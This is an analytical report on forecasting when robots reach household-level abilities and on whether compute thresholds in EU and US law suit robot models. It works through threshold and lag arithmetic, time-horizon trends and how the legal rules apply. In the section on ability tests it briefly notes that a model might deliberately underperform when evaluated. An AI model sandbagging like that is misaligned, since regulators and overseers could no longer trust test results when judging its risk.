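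Their positions on production are closer than they sound. If production starts at 10,000 robots a year and doubles annually, and no robot wears out, the total reaches 100 million in a little over 13 years and a billion in nearly 17. Both fall within Lee's range. If production tripled every year, it would take about 9 and 11 years. Lee accepts that manufacturing growth becomes quite predictable once it has begun, but he doubts that it has begun for robots anyone would want in such numbers.

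Lee's main reason is durability. The number of robots in use can't exceed annual production multiplied by the number of years each one lasts. A factory that makes a million a year can sustain 5 million working robots if they last five years, but only about 19,000 if they last a week. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, and notes that in most jobs a simpler, sturdier machine can already do 90% of the work.

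Tesla has the most ambitious target of the companies mentioned here. 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026) reports that its Fremont production line is meant to reach a million Optimus humanoids a year, that volume production should start around the fourth quarter of 2027, and that a larger factory is under construction in Austin. Tesla's record with HW3 is a good reason to treat those dates with caution. Even if Tesla meets them, the Fremont line alone would take 100 years to build 100 million robots.

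An AI system could have large physical effects without capable robots. Cotra raises the possibility that people could wear cameras and earpieces and carry out an AI's instructions. Lee thinks a society could run this way a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse.

### How long the lag lasts

The cases suggest lags of months for a better demonstration, roughly five to twenty years for reliable operation, and several more years for wide use. These are rough figures from a handful of examples. In most of them, the lag is counted from a demonstration because nobody knows when the hardware became sufficient. The examples also come from a period when people wrote the software with little help from AI, so the next lag could be shorter.

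How much harm a mistake does explains much of the variation in the lag. When a test robot fails to spread out a T-shirt, someone puts the T-shirt back and the robot tries again. A taxi company can't treat a closed freeway lane that way, so its cars have to be right about situations they rarely meet. Mistakes that do little harm aren't enough for quick progress, though. Dropping a parcel is seldom a disaster, but the lag in bin-picking may still have been long. Seegrid's vehicles had the easier job of moving around without touching anything, and the programs to do it already existed and needed only a faster computer.

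A robot cook has features of both. Ruining eggs in a laboratory does little harm, so the robot can fail many times there, and a general model may well learn quickly from that. But it also has to handle things without breaking them, and leaving a burner on in someone's home is a dangerous mistake, more like an error in the freeway lane than one with the T-shirt. The first convincing demonstration could therefore come soon after the necessary compute, while a cook that people would leave alone in the house could take many years longer.

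## Turning a threshold into a forecast

Once a forecaster has estimates of the threshold and the lag, getting a date takes one line of arithmetic:

years until the ability = log₁₀(*K* / *C*) ÷ *g* + lag

*K* is the threshold in FLOP, and *C* is the compute developers now use for this kind of system. Compute still has to grow by a factor of *K*/*C*, which is log₁₀(*K*/*C*) orders of magnitude (powers of ten). The growth rate *g* is the number of orders of magnitude compute gains each year. If compute grows fourfold a year, *g* is log₁₀ 4, or about 0.60.

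Epoch AI's trend line for the largest robotics models stood at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025. If it has kept rising fourfold a year, *C* is now about 10²⁵. If the threshold were 10²⁸ FLOP, a figure invented for this example, compute would have to grow by three orders of magnitude. Fourfold growth is 0.60 orders of magnitude a year, so this would take 3 ÷ 0.60 = 5 years. Adding a lag of six years makes the total 11 years, which puts the date in late 2037.

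The forecast also depends on *C*. The largest models of any kind use about a hundred times as much compute as the largest robot models, so a forecaster who expects a general model to run the robot starts from the higher figure and gets a date 3.3 years earlier.

A machine that acts in real time may have to pass one compute threshold for training and another for run time. The forecaster estimates when each will be crossed, takes the later date and adds the lag. A threshold that developers have already passed adds no time to the forecast. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was probably enough to match the brain, and a single B100 chip exceeds that. A forecaster who uses his figure as the run-time threshold, and thinks training compute is also sufficient, only has to forecast the lag.

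### Better algorithms, counted once

Cheaper chips and larger budgets raise *C*, while better algorithms lower *K* by reducing the operations needed for the same ability. The retrospective on Cotra's forecast found that algorithms made each FLOP about three times as productive every year. At that rate, the threshold after *t* years is *K*/3ᵗ, while the available compute is *C* × 4ᵗ. The two are equal when 12ᵗ = *K*/*C*, so a thousandfold gap closes in 2.8 years, compared with 5 years if only compute grew.

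Forecasters who use effective compute keep the threshold fixed and raise *C* instead, which gives the same answer. But a forecaster who takes a growth rate for effective compute from one source and a falling threshold from another counts algorithmic progress twice. The gap then appears to close 36-fold a year, and the calculated time to the crossing is 1.9 years.

It is also easy to count improvements in chips twice. Training runs grow partly because each dollar buys more FLOP, so the fourfold growth already includes cheaper hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes the fall to hardware, algorithms and economic forces such as competition. Multiplying that figure by a separate allowance for chips or algorithms would count their effects twice.

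The overlap between algorithmic progress and the lag is harder to spot. Better algorithms lower a threshold derived from a scaling law, because that threshold describes an existing method. But a threshold derived from the brain assumes software that nobody has written, and finding that software takes up most of the lag. Forecasters who start from the brain should therefore use algorithmic progress to shorten the lag, not to lower the threshold.

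Estimates of algorithmic progress also vary widely. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, proposes a 60-fold yearly improvement, though a commenter calls such estimates too high. At 60-fold, the thousandfold gap would close in about 20 months. But catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match something a model can already do. The compute needed to do something for the first time may fall much more slowly, and a forecast about an egg in an unfamiliar kitchen depends on that second rate.

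### Four orders of magnitude

If a forecaster knows only that the threshold lies between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, fourfold annual growth spreads the possible crossing dates over 4 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.6 years. Even this range may be too narrow, since Sartor and Thompson's confidence interval for the compute that cuts a robot's failures tenfold spans about five and a half orders of magnitude, or nine years of growth.

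The earlier cases suggest lags from months for a demonstration to as much as twenty years for reliable service. With a lag of two to ten years, the example gives these totals:

| Threshold | Years to crossing | Total with a 2-year lag | Total with a 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7 | 3.7 | 11.7 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 5.0 | 7.0 | 15.0 |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 8.3 | 10.3 | 18.3 |

The lag contributes eight years of uncertainty and the threshold 6.6, so the lag matters slightly more. If every lag in its range is equally likely, every order of magnitude in the threshold's range is equally likely, and the two are independent, the lag accounts for 59% of the variance. The middle 90% of outcomes then runs from about 6 to 16 years, or from late 2032 to late 2042.

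Faster growth makes the lag matter more. If compute grows twelve-fold a year, counting algorithmic progress, the same four orders of magnitude of uncertainty in the threshold spread the crossing date over only 3.7 years, and the lag accounts for 82% of the variance. Better estimates of the threshold would then narrow the forecast very little.

Moderate errors in the growth rate change the forecast less. If compute grows threefold or fivefold a year instead of fourfold, the date for the lowest threshold moves by less than half a year. The date for the highest threshold moves about two years later with threefold growth and about one year earlier with fivefold growth, because the error accumulates for longer.

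But growth could also slow sharply. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI, and its compute spending grows about fourfold a year. After five more years at that pace, it would be spending about $41 trillion a year, more than the current annual GDP of the United States. Robotics has more room to grow because it starts so far behind, but the upper thresholds in the example are well beyond today's largest runs of any kind. If budgets stopped growing and only chips improved, each further tenfold increase in compute would take between five and six years.

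Growth could speed up as well. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic's research in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result: capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If *g* doubled, the crossing time and its spread would both halve. AI that does research might also shorten the lag, but less where the lag comes from robots still dropping things.

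### What the current figures measure

No published growth rate fits every purpose, because some rates describe how much compute developers can afford and others describe how cheaply or quickly a trained model runs.

| Quantity | Change per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest general and robot models | Up 4- to 5-fold | Total FLOP |
| Compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI | Up 4-fold and 3-fold | Money, for training and for running models |
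| Record capacity of a single data centre | Up 3.3-fold | FLOP/s in one place |
| Price of computing | Down by about a third | Cost |
| Cost of a given benchmark score | Down 13-fold | Cost |
| World capacity for running AI agents | Up 4.6-fold | Total throughput |
| Memory speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips | Up 1.4-fold | A limit on latency |

The spending, data-centre and agent-capacity rows come from Epoch AI. The memory row is based on two chips in the earlier table. The B100, announced in 2024, reads its memory four times as fast as the A100 from 2020.

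The thirteen-fold figure comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a September estimate from Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. Roodman and Bye write that the thirteen-fold rate is six times faster than the fall in the price of computing. If they are comparing exponential rates, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year.

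That leaves a roughly 8.5-fold yearly fall in cost that cheaper computing doesn't explain. Some of this fall comes from competition, so the formula can't count all of it as algorithmic progress. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, and suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability. The fall is also measured only from when a model first reaches the score, so the figure can help predict how soon a robot cook becomes affordable after the first one works, but not when the first one will work.

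Other ways of measuring prices give slower declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found from 21,024 posted prices that the price of a given quality of model roughly halved each year over 2025 to 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Excluding benchmarks flagged because their questions may have leaked into training data changed Zhu's estimate of the yearly rate by two-thirds.

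### Cheaper is not always faster

Some savings, such as serving more users at once or accepting a lower profit, don't make an answer arrive sooner, but using a smaller model or fewer tokens usually does. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to get about 27% of the problems right. That December, GPT-5.2 used 5 million to do the same. The cost fell only about threefold, because the newer model's tokens were more expensive, but the number of tokens fell more than eightfold. At the same speed per token, the delay would have fallen by the same factor as the number of tokens.

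These rates lead to very different dates for a run-time threshold. GPT-6 Astra would pass about half the live games in Gym-Anything-RT if it were 16 times as fast. Memory speed doubles about every two years, so a sixteenfold gain would take 8 years if the model speeds up in proportion. It would take 24 years if top speed rises only with the cube root of memory speed, as Epoch AI's analysis of large deployments suggests. It would take 10 months if token counts kept falling as they did on FrontierMath. The 10-month estimate relies on one pair of models on one mathematics test, which is a poor basis for a trend, but the comparison shows that a latency forecast depends mostly on whether models learn to use fewer tokens.

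A robot that carries its own computer also needs a model small enough to run on it. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. That suggests a robot could carry a capable model soon after one first runs in a data centre. But the comparison uses measures such as science questions and user ratings, which don't require an answer in milliseconds, and a robot's chip reads its memory more slowly than a consumer graphics card does.

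### Forecasting from performance instead

A forecaster can leave out compute by measuring what models do and extending the trend. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. To find it, METR times people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the models' success rate against the human times.

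In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, and the longest horizon of a public model at up to 27 hours. A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had already reported tenfold growth and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but growth had not slowed by November. At this pace, it would take about 22 months for models to reach tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours).

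This method needs no threshold and no separate lag, because the trend already reflects how long developers took to turn compute into ability. It also tolerates large errors in the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long tasks take humans could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At the current pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 would shift the forecast by a little over four months.

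Other errors are more serious. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that horizons extrapolated from METR's were 33 and 41 times as long, at 80% success, as those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. If both measures grew at METR's pace, the horizon on real work would lag by about a year and a half, but Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October.

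### Why the trend does not carry over to kitchens

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), time horizons for software, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months. The time Tesla's self-driving software drove between failures doubled about every 20 months. Going from 99% to 99.99% reliability would take two years at a 3.6-month doubling time and eleven years at Tesla's. The driving estimate predates the current software, and METR treats all these estimates as noisy, but driving is the only physical task in the comparison.

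Operating a computer by looking at the screen might be a more hopeful guide for household robots. Horizons for that work were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Household robots could follow that pattern or Tesla's. METR studied too few areas with short horizons to tell whether such areas usually catch up.

Human time may also be the wrong measure of difficulty for physical work. A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. METR found that this doesn't hold for questions about videos, where video length hardly affected success. The relationship seems even weaker for physical tasks. Astra failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, which takes a person seconds, yet models of its generation can write software that takes a person a day.

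The horizon also doesn't account for the machine's own delay. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model works on it. The software tasks don't change while the model computes, so a model that became ten times slower could keep its 27-hour horizon but act too late to keep an egg from burning.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for AI working near a hot stove. On METR's original tasks, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. On that curve, a model succeeds 99% of the time on tasks about 200 times shorter than its 50% horizon, so a 27-hour horizon at 50% becomes 8 minutes at 99%. At the current pace, models would reach 99% reliability on a given task about 2.3 years after reaching 50%. These are rough estimates that extend the curve well past the data.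 METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks.

Automatic checking probably explains part of the fast trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and a model can practise quickly by trial and error. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful. A robot's work is often easy to judge but slow to repeat, which slows practice by trial and error.

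A trend measured on physical tasks would be a better guide. XDOF's robot test is a start, but two versions of Astra are too few to show whether growth is exponential. A fixed set of kitchen tasks, run every few months and timed without pauses, would help forecasters more than another estimate of the brain's compute.

### A warning, a range or a date

Both methods can support an early warning, which needs only the earliest plausible date. In the example, with the lowest threshold, twelve-fold growth and the shortest lag, the ability arrives in 2.9 years, in late 2029. If a general model runs the robot, the relevant compute has already passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so only the two-year lag remains. The warning fails if the true threshold or lag is below the assumed range, so a cautious forecaster would set low minimums for both.

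A range is also defensible if the forecaster publishes the inputs, because readers can then at least substitute their own. *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion of Cotra's forecast, includes a comment that a reasonable variant of the model could have produced earlier dates. With this many adjustable inputs, a forecaster can reach a preferred answer without making any single choice that looks unreasonable.

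The method is too imprecise to give a single date. If compute grows fourfold a year, predicting the crossing to within a year would require knowing the threshold to within a factor of four and the lag almost exactly. Failed forecasts will also improve the estimate only slowly. In the example, robot training passes 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028, but because the lag could be as long as ten years, nobody could rule out that threshold until 2038.

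## Whether a compute threshold works as a trigger for regulation

Legislators have to pick one number for a compute threshold, even when uncertain forecasters would give a range, because developers need to know whether the law applies to them. The EU and several American states have already picked numbers, mainly with language models in mind, and those numbers have some odd effects when applied to models that control robots.

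### The thresholds in law

One of the EU's two thresholds is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

The lower threshold helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Developers of these models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. The test is only indicative. A model that passes it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails it can still be general-purpose if it does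 a wide range of tasks well.

EU legislators postponed many of the Act's other rules in 2026, but the National Law Review reports that they kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

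American states combine compute with company size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Any developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has a similar law for large developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

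The US federal government also set thresholds in a 2023 executive order, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order as revoked.

### Why regulators count operations

Heim and Koessler defend training compute largely on practical grounds. A developer can calculate it from facts it already has. In the Commission's version of the formula,

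*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how many seconds they run, *H* is each chip's top speed and *U* is the fraction of that speed they achieve on average. Ten thousand H100 chips at half speed reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days.

A developer has to reserve the chips for a training run of that size well in advance, so it can estimate the total compute before training begins. The Commission expects it to make this estimate, and to give notice within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The company that rents out the chips can also check the figure without seeing the training data or the model's design, because it knows how many chips ran and for how long.

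Using more compute also costs more money. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, chip time costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. Thresholds at those levels therefore exempt students and most small companies.

Compute is still not a good measure of danger. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but each of these relations is loose. Real-time tasks weaken the link further, because a model can have an ability but be too slow to use it. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a compute threshold should determine only which developers must notify regulators and study their models more closely, and that the precautions developers must take should depend on the results of those studies. They also think most AI rules shouldn't depend on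 compute at all. A biased hiring program, for example, can harm applicants even if it took very little compute to build.

### Objections and replies

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are short-sighted. In Ansari's summary, Hooker argues that the relation between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore what developers can do with a model after training. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but reply that Hooker criticises thresholds for failing at something they shouldn't be used for. They also expect the relation between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

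A more specific objection is that developers can get around the threshold. Ansari cites four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute at run time. The Commission's guidelines address much of this. A developer that builds on existing weights (a model's learned parameters) must count the compute that went into them. It must also count the compute used to generate private training data, including data it discarded. But it needn't count run-time compute, or the compute used to train a larger model that it distils into a smaller one by training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs.

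Ansari gives an example in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches one trained with 10²⁶ by reasoning longer or trying many answers. This loophole is serious for desk work but much less so for a robot at a hot stove, because longer reasoning delays the robot's actions. In Gym-Anything-RT, the set of small visual games described earlier, extra reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra a lot when the games were paused but hardly at all when they were live. Trying many answers in parallel might still help, since it needs more chips but not much more time. Distillation is probably a more important loophole for real-time systems, because it produces the small, fast models that robots need.

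The threshold can also go out of date. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a regulator who wanted to keep covering models with that ability would have to lower the threshold at the same rate. But cheaper training also brings more small developers above any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that regulators may learn that the models just above the threshold are harmless, which would be another reason to raise it.

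The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, based on an internal note from February. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. Ansari's September review still gives the threshold as 10²⁵.

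### How many models cross the line

A threshold that singled out a handful of models in 2024 will soon cover a crowd. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how large. They projected the total compute used for AI, with median growth of 4.1-fold a year, and assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. A thousand simulations gave these totals, with 90% intervals in brackets:

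| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within its 90% intervals, but this is a weak test because they had built the method with data from the same years. Their median estimate for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, against an actual count of 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to match the record.

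The number of models the EU will supervise may also differ from these totals. It could be lower because some developers won't release their models in Europe and some image and video models may not qualify as general-purpose. It could be higher because the database behind the forecast includes only notable models, and because companies that heavily modify a model can take on duties of their own.

Even so, the workload looks heavy. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. If the median forecast is right and the unit adds no staff, each person would have about two models by the end of 2026 and between four and five by the end of 2028.

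Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, it would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. In the median forecast, 48 models cross 10²⁵ FLOP during 2028 (the figure of 165 is a running total), so a moving threshold would cut that year's new cases by about two-thirds.

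With a moving threshold, however, a developer could no longer be sure before training whether its model would count, because a rival might finish a larger run first. A moving threshold also makes sense only if the danger comes from being near the frontier. An ability that is dangerous whoever has it remains dangerous when somebody else trains a bigger model.

Fixed and moving thresholds give opposite results for robots. Epoch AI's trend line for the largest robot models was about a hundred times below its line for the largest models of any kind, and both were rising at about the same pace. If that continues, robot models will never come within a factor of ten of the frontier, so a moving threshold will never cover them. A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover the largest robot models about now, if they count as general-purpose.

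### Is a robot model general-purpose?

The examples in the European Commission's guidelines don't include robots. The nearest cases are models trained only to play chess or video games, or only to model physical systems. The Commission considers these out of scope even if they were trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, because they can't generate language, images or video from text and can do only a narrow set of tasks.

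Applying the same reasoning to models from earlier sections, and assuming that companies sold them in the EU, gives these results:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | What it produces | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.1 × 10²² | Robot movements | Not general-purpose |
| Largest RoboJEPA model | 9.5 × 10²² | Predictions of what a robot's cameras will see | Not general-purpose |
| GR00T-N1.5 | More than 10²³ | Robot movements | Probably not general-purpose |
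| Largest Cosmos model | 3 × 10²⁴ | Video of how a scene might develop | Probably general-purpose, below the systemic-risk threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed, presumably well above 10²⁵ | Text and code | General-purpose, presumed to pose systemic risk |

The output test can give odd results, as the Cosmos row shows. This part of the Act probably imposes duties for the video generator, which can't act in the physical world, but probably none for a robot model trained on its videos.

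GR00T-N1.5 is harder to classify than the table suggests. Like many robot models, it contains a vision-language model, which could in principle write text. If that is enough to pass the output test, its status depends on whether it can do "a wide range of distinct tasks". Folding laundry, loading a dishwasher and frying an egg seem like distinct tasks, but the robot's maker could argue that they are all one task, moving household objects. The Commission chose language as its main test because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it wrote that no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities. A robot that could do most jobs in an unfamiliar house would be a good counterexample. The guidelines allow for such exceptions but aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

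The need to act in time also tends to keep robot models under the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. For ordinary language models, the Commission approximates training compute as 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The largest *D* in its worked examples is 36 trillion. With that much data, a model needs about 46 billion parameters to reach the threshold. At one byte per parameter, a Jetson Thor, the robot chip discussed earlier, takes 0.17 seconds to read such a model from memory once. A 7-billion-parameter model can respond much faster, but it would need 238 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Developers who shrink a model so that it can react in time therefore usually reduce its training compute as well, and they may have fewer legal duties for it even though it is better at tasks like catching the egg.

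The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk when its compute is below the threshold. As Heim and Koessler note, the criteria include the number of users, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. These criteria could cover a model that used modest compute but runs a very large number of robots, though only if the model is general-purpose.

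### When a large model directs a small one

Suppose a robot cook uses a reasoner trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to decide what to do, and a controller trained with 10²² FLOP to move its arms. The rules for general-purpose models still apply when a company builds such a model into a product, so the reasoner's developer has the full set of duties. The guidelines don't provide for adding the compute of two separately trained models that work side by side, so the controller is assessed on its own compute, and its developer has no duties for it under this part of the Act.

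Other designs that do the same job can have a different legal status:

- **One merged model.** The robot company attaches a movement generator to the reasoner's weights and trains the whole. The reasoner's compute now counts towards the merged model. But the robot company takes on the duties of a model developer only if its own training used more than about a third of the original compute. Here that would be 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than any known robot-specific training.
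- **A distilled model.** The reasoner generates examples, and a small on-board model learns from them. The compute used to generate private examples counts, but the reasoner's own training doesn't. The small model could stay below 10²⁵ FLOP and still behave much like its teacher.
- **A program.** The reasoner writes ordinary code that runs the arms, much as GPT-6 Astra wrote scripts to play the live games. The part that acts in time then has no training compute at all.

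Which part should count depends on what the regulator is worried about. A threshold on training compute identifies the reasoner, which is the right part to examine if the worry is that a machine could plan something harmful. But if the worry is that the robot will scald a child, the regulator needs to examine the reasoner, the controller, the arm and the network delay together, because the robot could reach the burner 90 seconds late even if each part passed its own test.

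The duty to report incidents covers part of the gap. The Commission counts a malfunction as an incident if it leads "directly or indirectly" to serious harm, so the reasoner's developer may have to report a kitchen fire that began with a bad plan. If a small stand-alone model started the same fire, these rules would not require a report, though other safety laws might.

### A lower threshold for robots

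If robot models fall below the general thresholds, a legislator could write a separate one for them, as the revoked American order did for biology. Heim and Koessler suggest judging such thresholds by whether more training compute reliably brings more risk in that field and by how many developers the threshold would cover.

Robotics does poorly on both. More training makes robots better, but estimates of how fast vary widely, and the data and training method also matter. A threshold low enough to matter would also cover a great many developers. At the 2024 prices given above, 10²³ FLOP costs about $70,000, and the training compute behind π0.5, which falls below that threshold, would cost about $43,000. Heim and Koessler have the same worry about specialised biological tools, which, like robot models, take about a hundredth of the compute of general models.

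A compute threshold for robots would also have to specify which compute counts. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, since later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and, with one exception they found, at most about 14%. The exception is Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning used about twice as much compute as its main run, so counting only the main run would miss two-thirds of its total.

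### Run-time compute

Ansari finds that the threshold regimes in the EU, the US and the UK attach no duties to the computation a model uses while it runs. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict that computation, and found that commercial technology already exists for 15. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and gave five of them the same rating. But the ratings apply to large commercial services whose operators cooperate, and Ansari treats models that run on local hardware as a gap in coverage. A regulator could use these methods on a reasoner in a data centre, but they would do little about a controller that runs on a robot's own chip.

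A limit in FLOP/s would also cover the wrong machines. A high-end gaming card can do more operations per second than the 7-billion-parameter controller in the earlier example needed, so a threshold low enough to cover the robot would also cover the gaming PC. A limit on a fleet's total compute is more promising, since a million robots at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each add up to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, as much as a large computing cluster. But that total mostly reflects the number of robots, which a regulator could count directly.

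### Tests on a running clock

Regulators could also test the ability itself in real time, but the result would depend heavily on how fast the test environment runs. GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed 9% of the games in Gym-Anything-RT when they ran live and 75% when they waited for its responses. A regulator who saw only the first number might conclude that there was little to worry about. A distilled copy or a faster chip could then raise the score, and the faster chip would involve no new training to report. Testing at several speeds would show how much more the model could already do on faster hardware.

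Heim and Koessler think tests of ability come closer to measuring risk than compute does, but they list several weaknesses. Nobody can test a model before it exists. Small changes in wording can change the results, and a low score doesn't prove that an ability is absent. A developer might also deliberately make a model underperform, or the model might do so itself.

How much that last problem matters depends on what a high score leads to. A developer has a reason to score low if a high score brings extra duties. But if a robot needs a high score before it can be sold, the developer has a reason to raise the score, perhaps by training on the test. The test also has to measure something relevant to the regulator's decision. The agents in RT-Safe completed most tasks in a moving world, but hardly any without a safety event. A regulator could use the completion rate to help judge whether a machine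 is capable enough to need attention, and the safety record to help judge whether it should be allowed in a kitchen.

### Duties by company size

Revenue is even easier to check than compute, and a revenue threshold doesn't become obsolete as algorithms improve. It also puts the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them. The state laws apply the full set of duties only to companies that have both a model above the compute threshold and high revenue. Robotics start-ups will often have neither. Tesla has the revenue, but California's law applies only to models built for a wide range of tasks, which probably excludes software that only drives a car.

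A legislator could drop the compute condition and regulate any large company that sells autonomous robots. This would cover Tesla however much compute it used to train its models. The drawback is that revenue comes after the product works, so a small company could be the first to build a very capable robot and have no duties until it had sold thousands.

### Approval by use

Governments don't consider how much compute went into a driverless car when deciding whether to allow it on the road. In November, California barred Waymo from freeways because of what its cars had done in construction zones, but let the city service continue. A compute threshold can't separate freeway driving from city driving, because the same model does both.

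The EU is moving towards this approach for robots. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) name autonomous machines and robots among the products that the 2026 amendments affect most. The amendments moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI in products on that list. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply from 2 August 2028. These requirements will depend on what the machine does and how it could hurt someone, so having a tiny model won't exempt a robot from them.

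Tesla hopes to begin volume production of its Optimus humanoid around the end of 2027, some months before that date. Ordinary machine-safety law applies in the meantime, but it was written mostly for machines that repeat known movements in known places.

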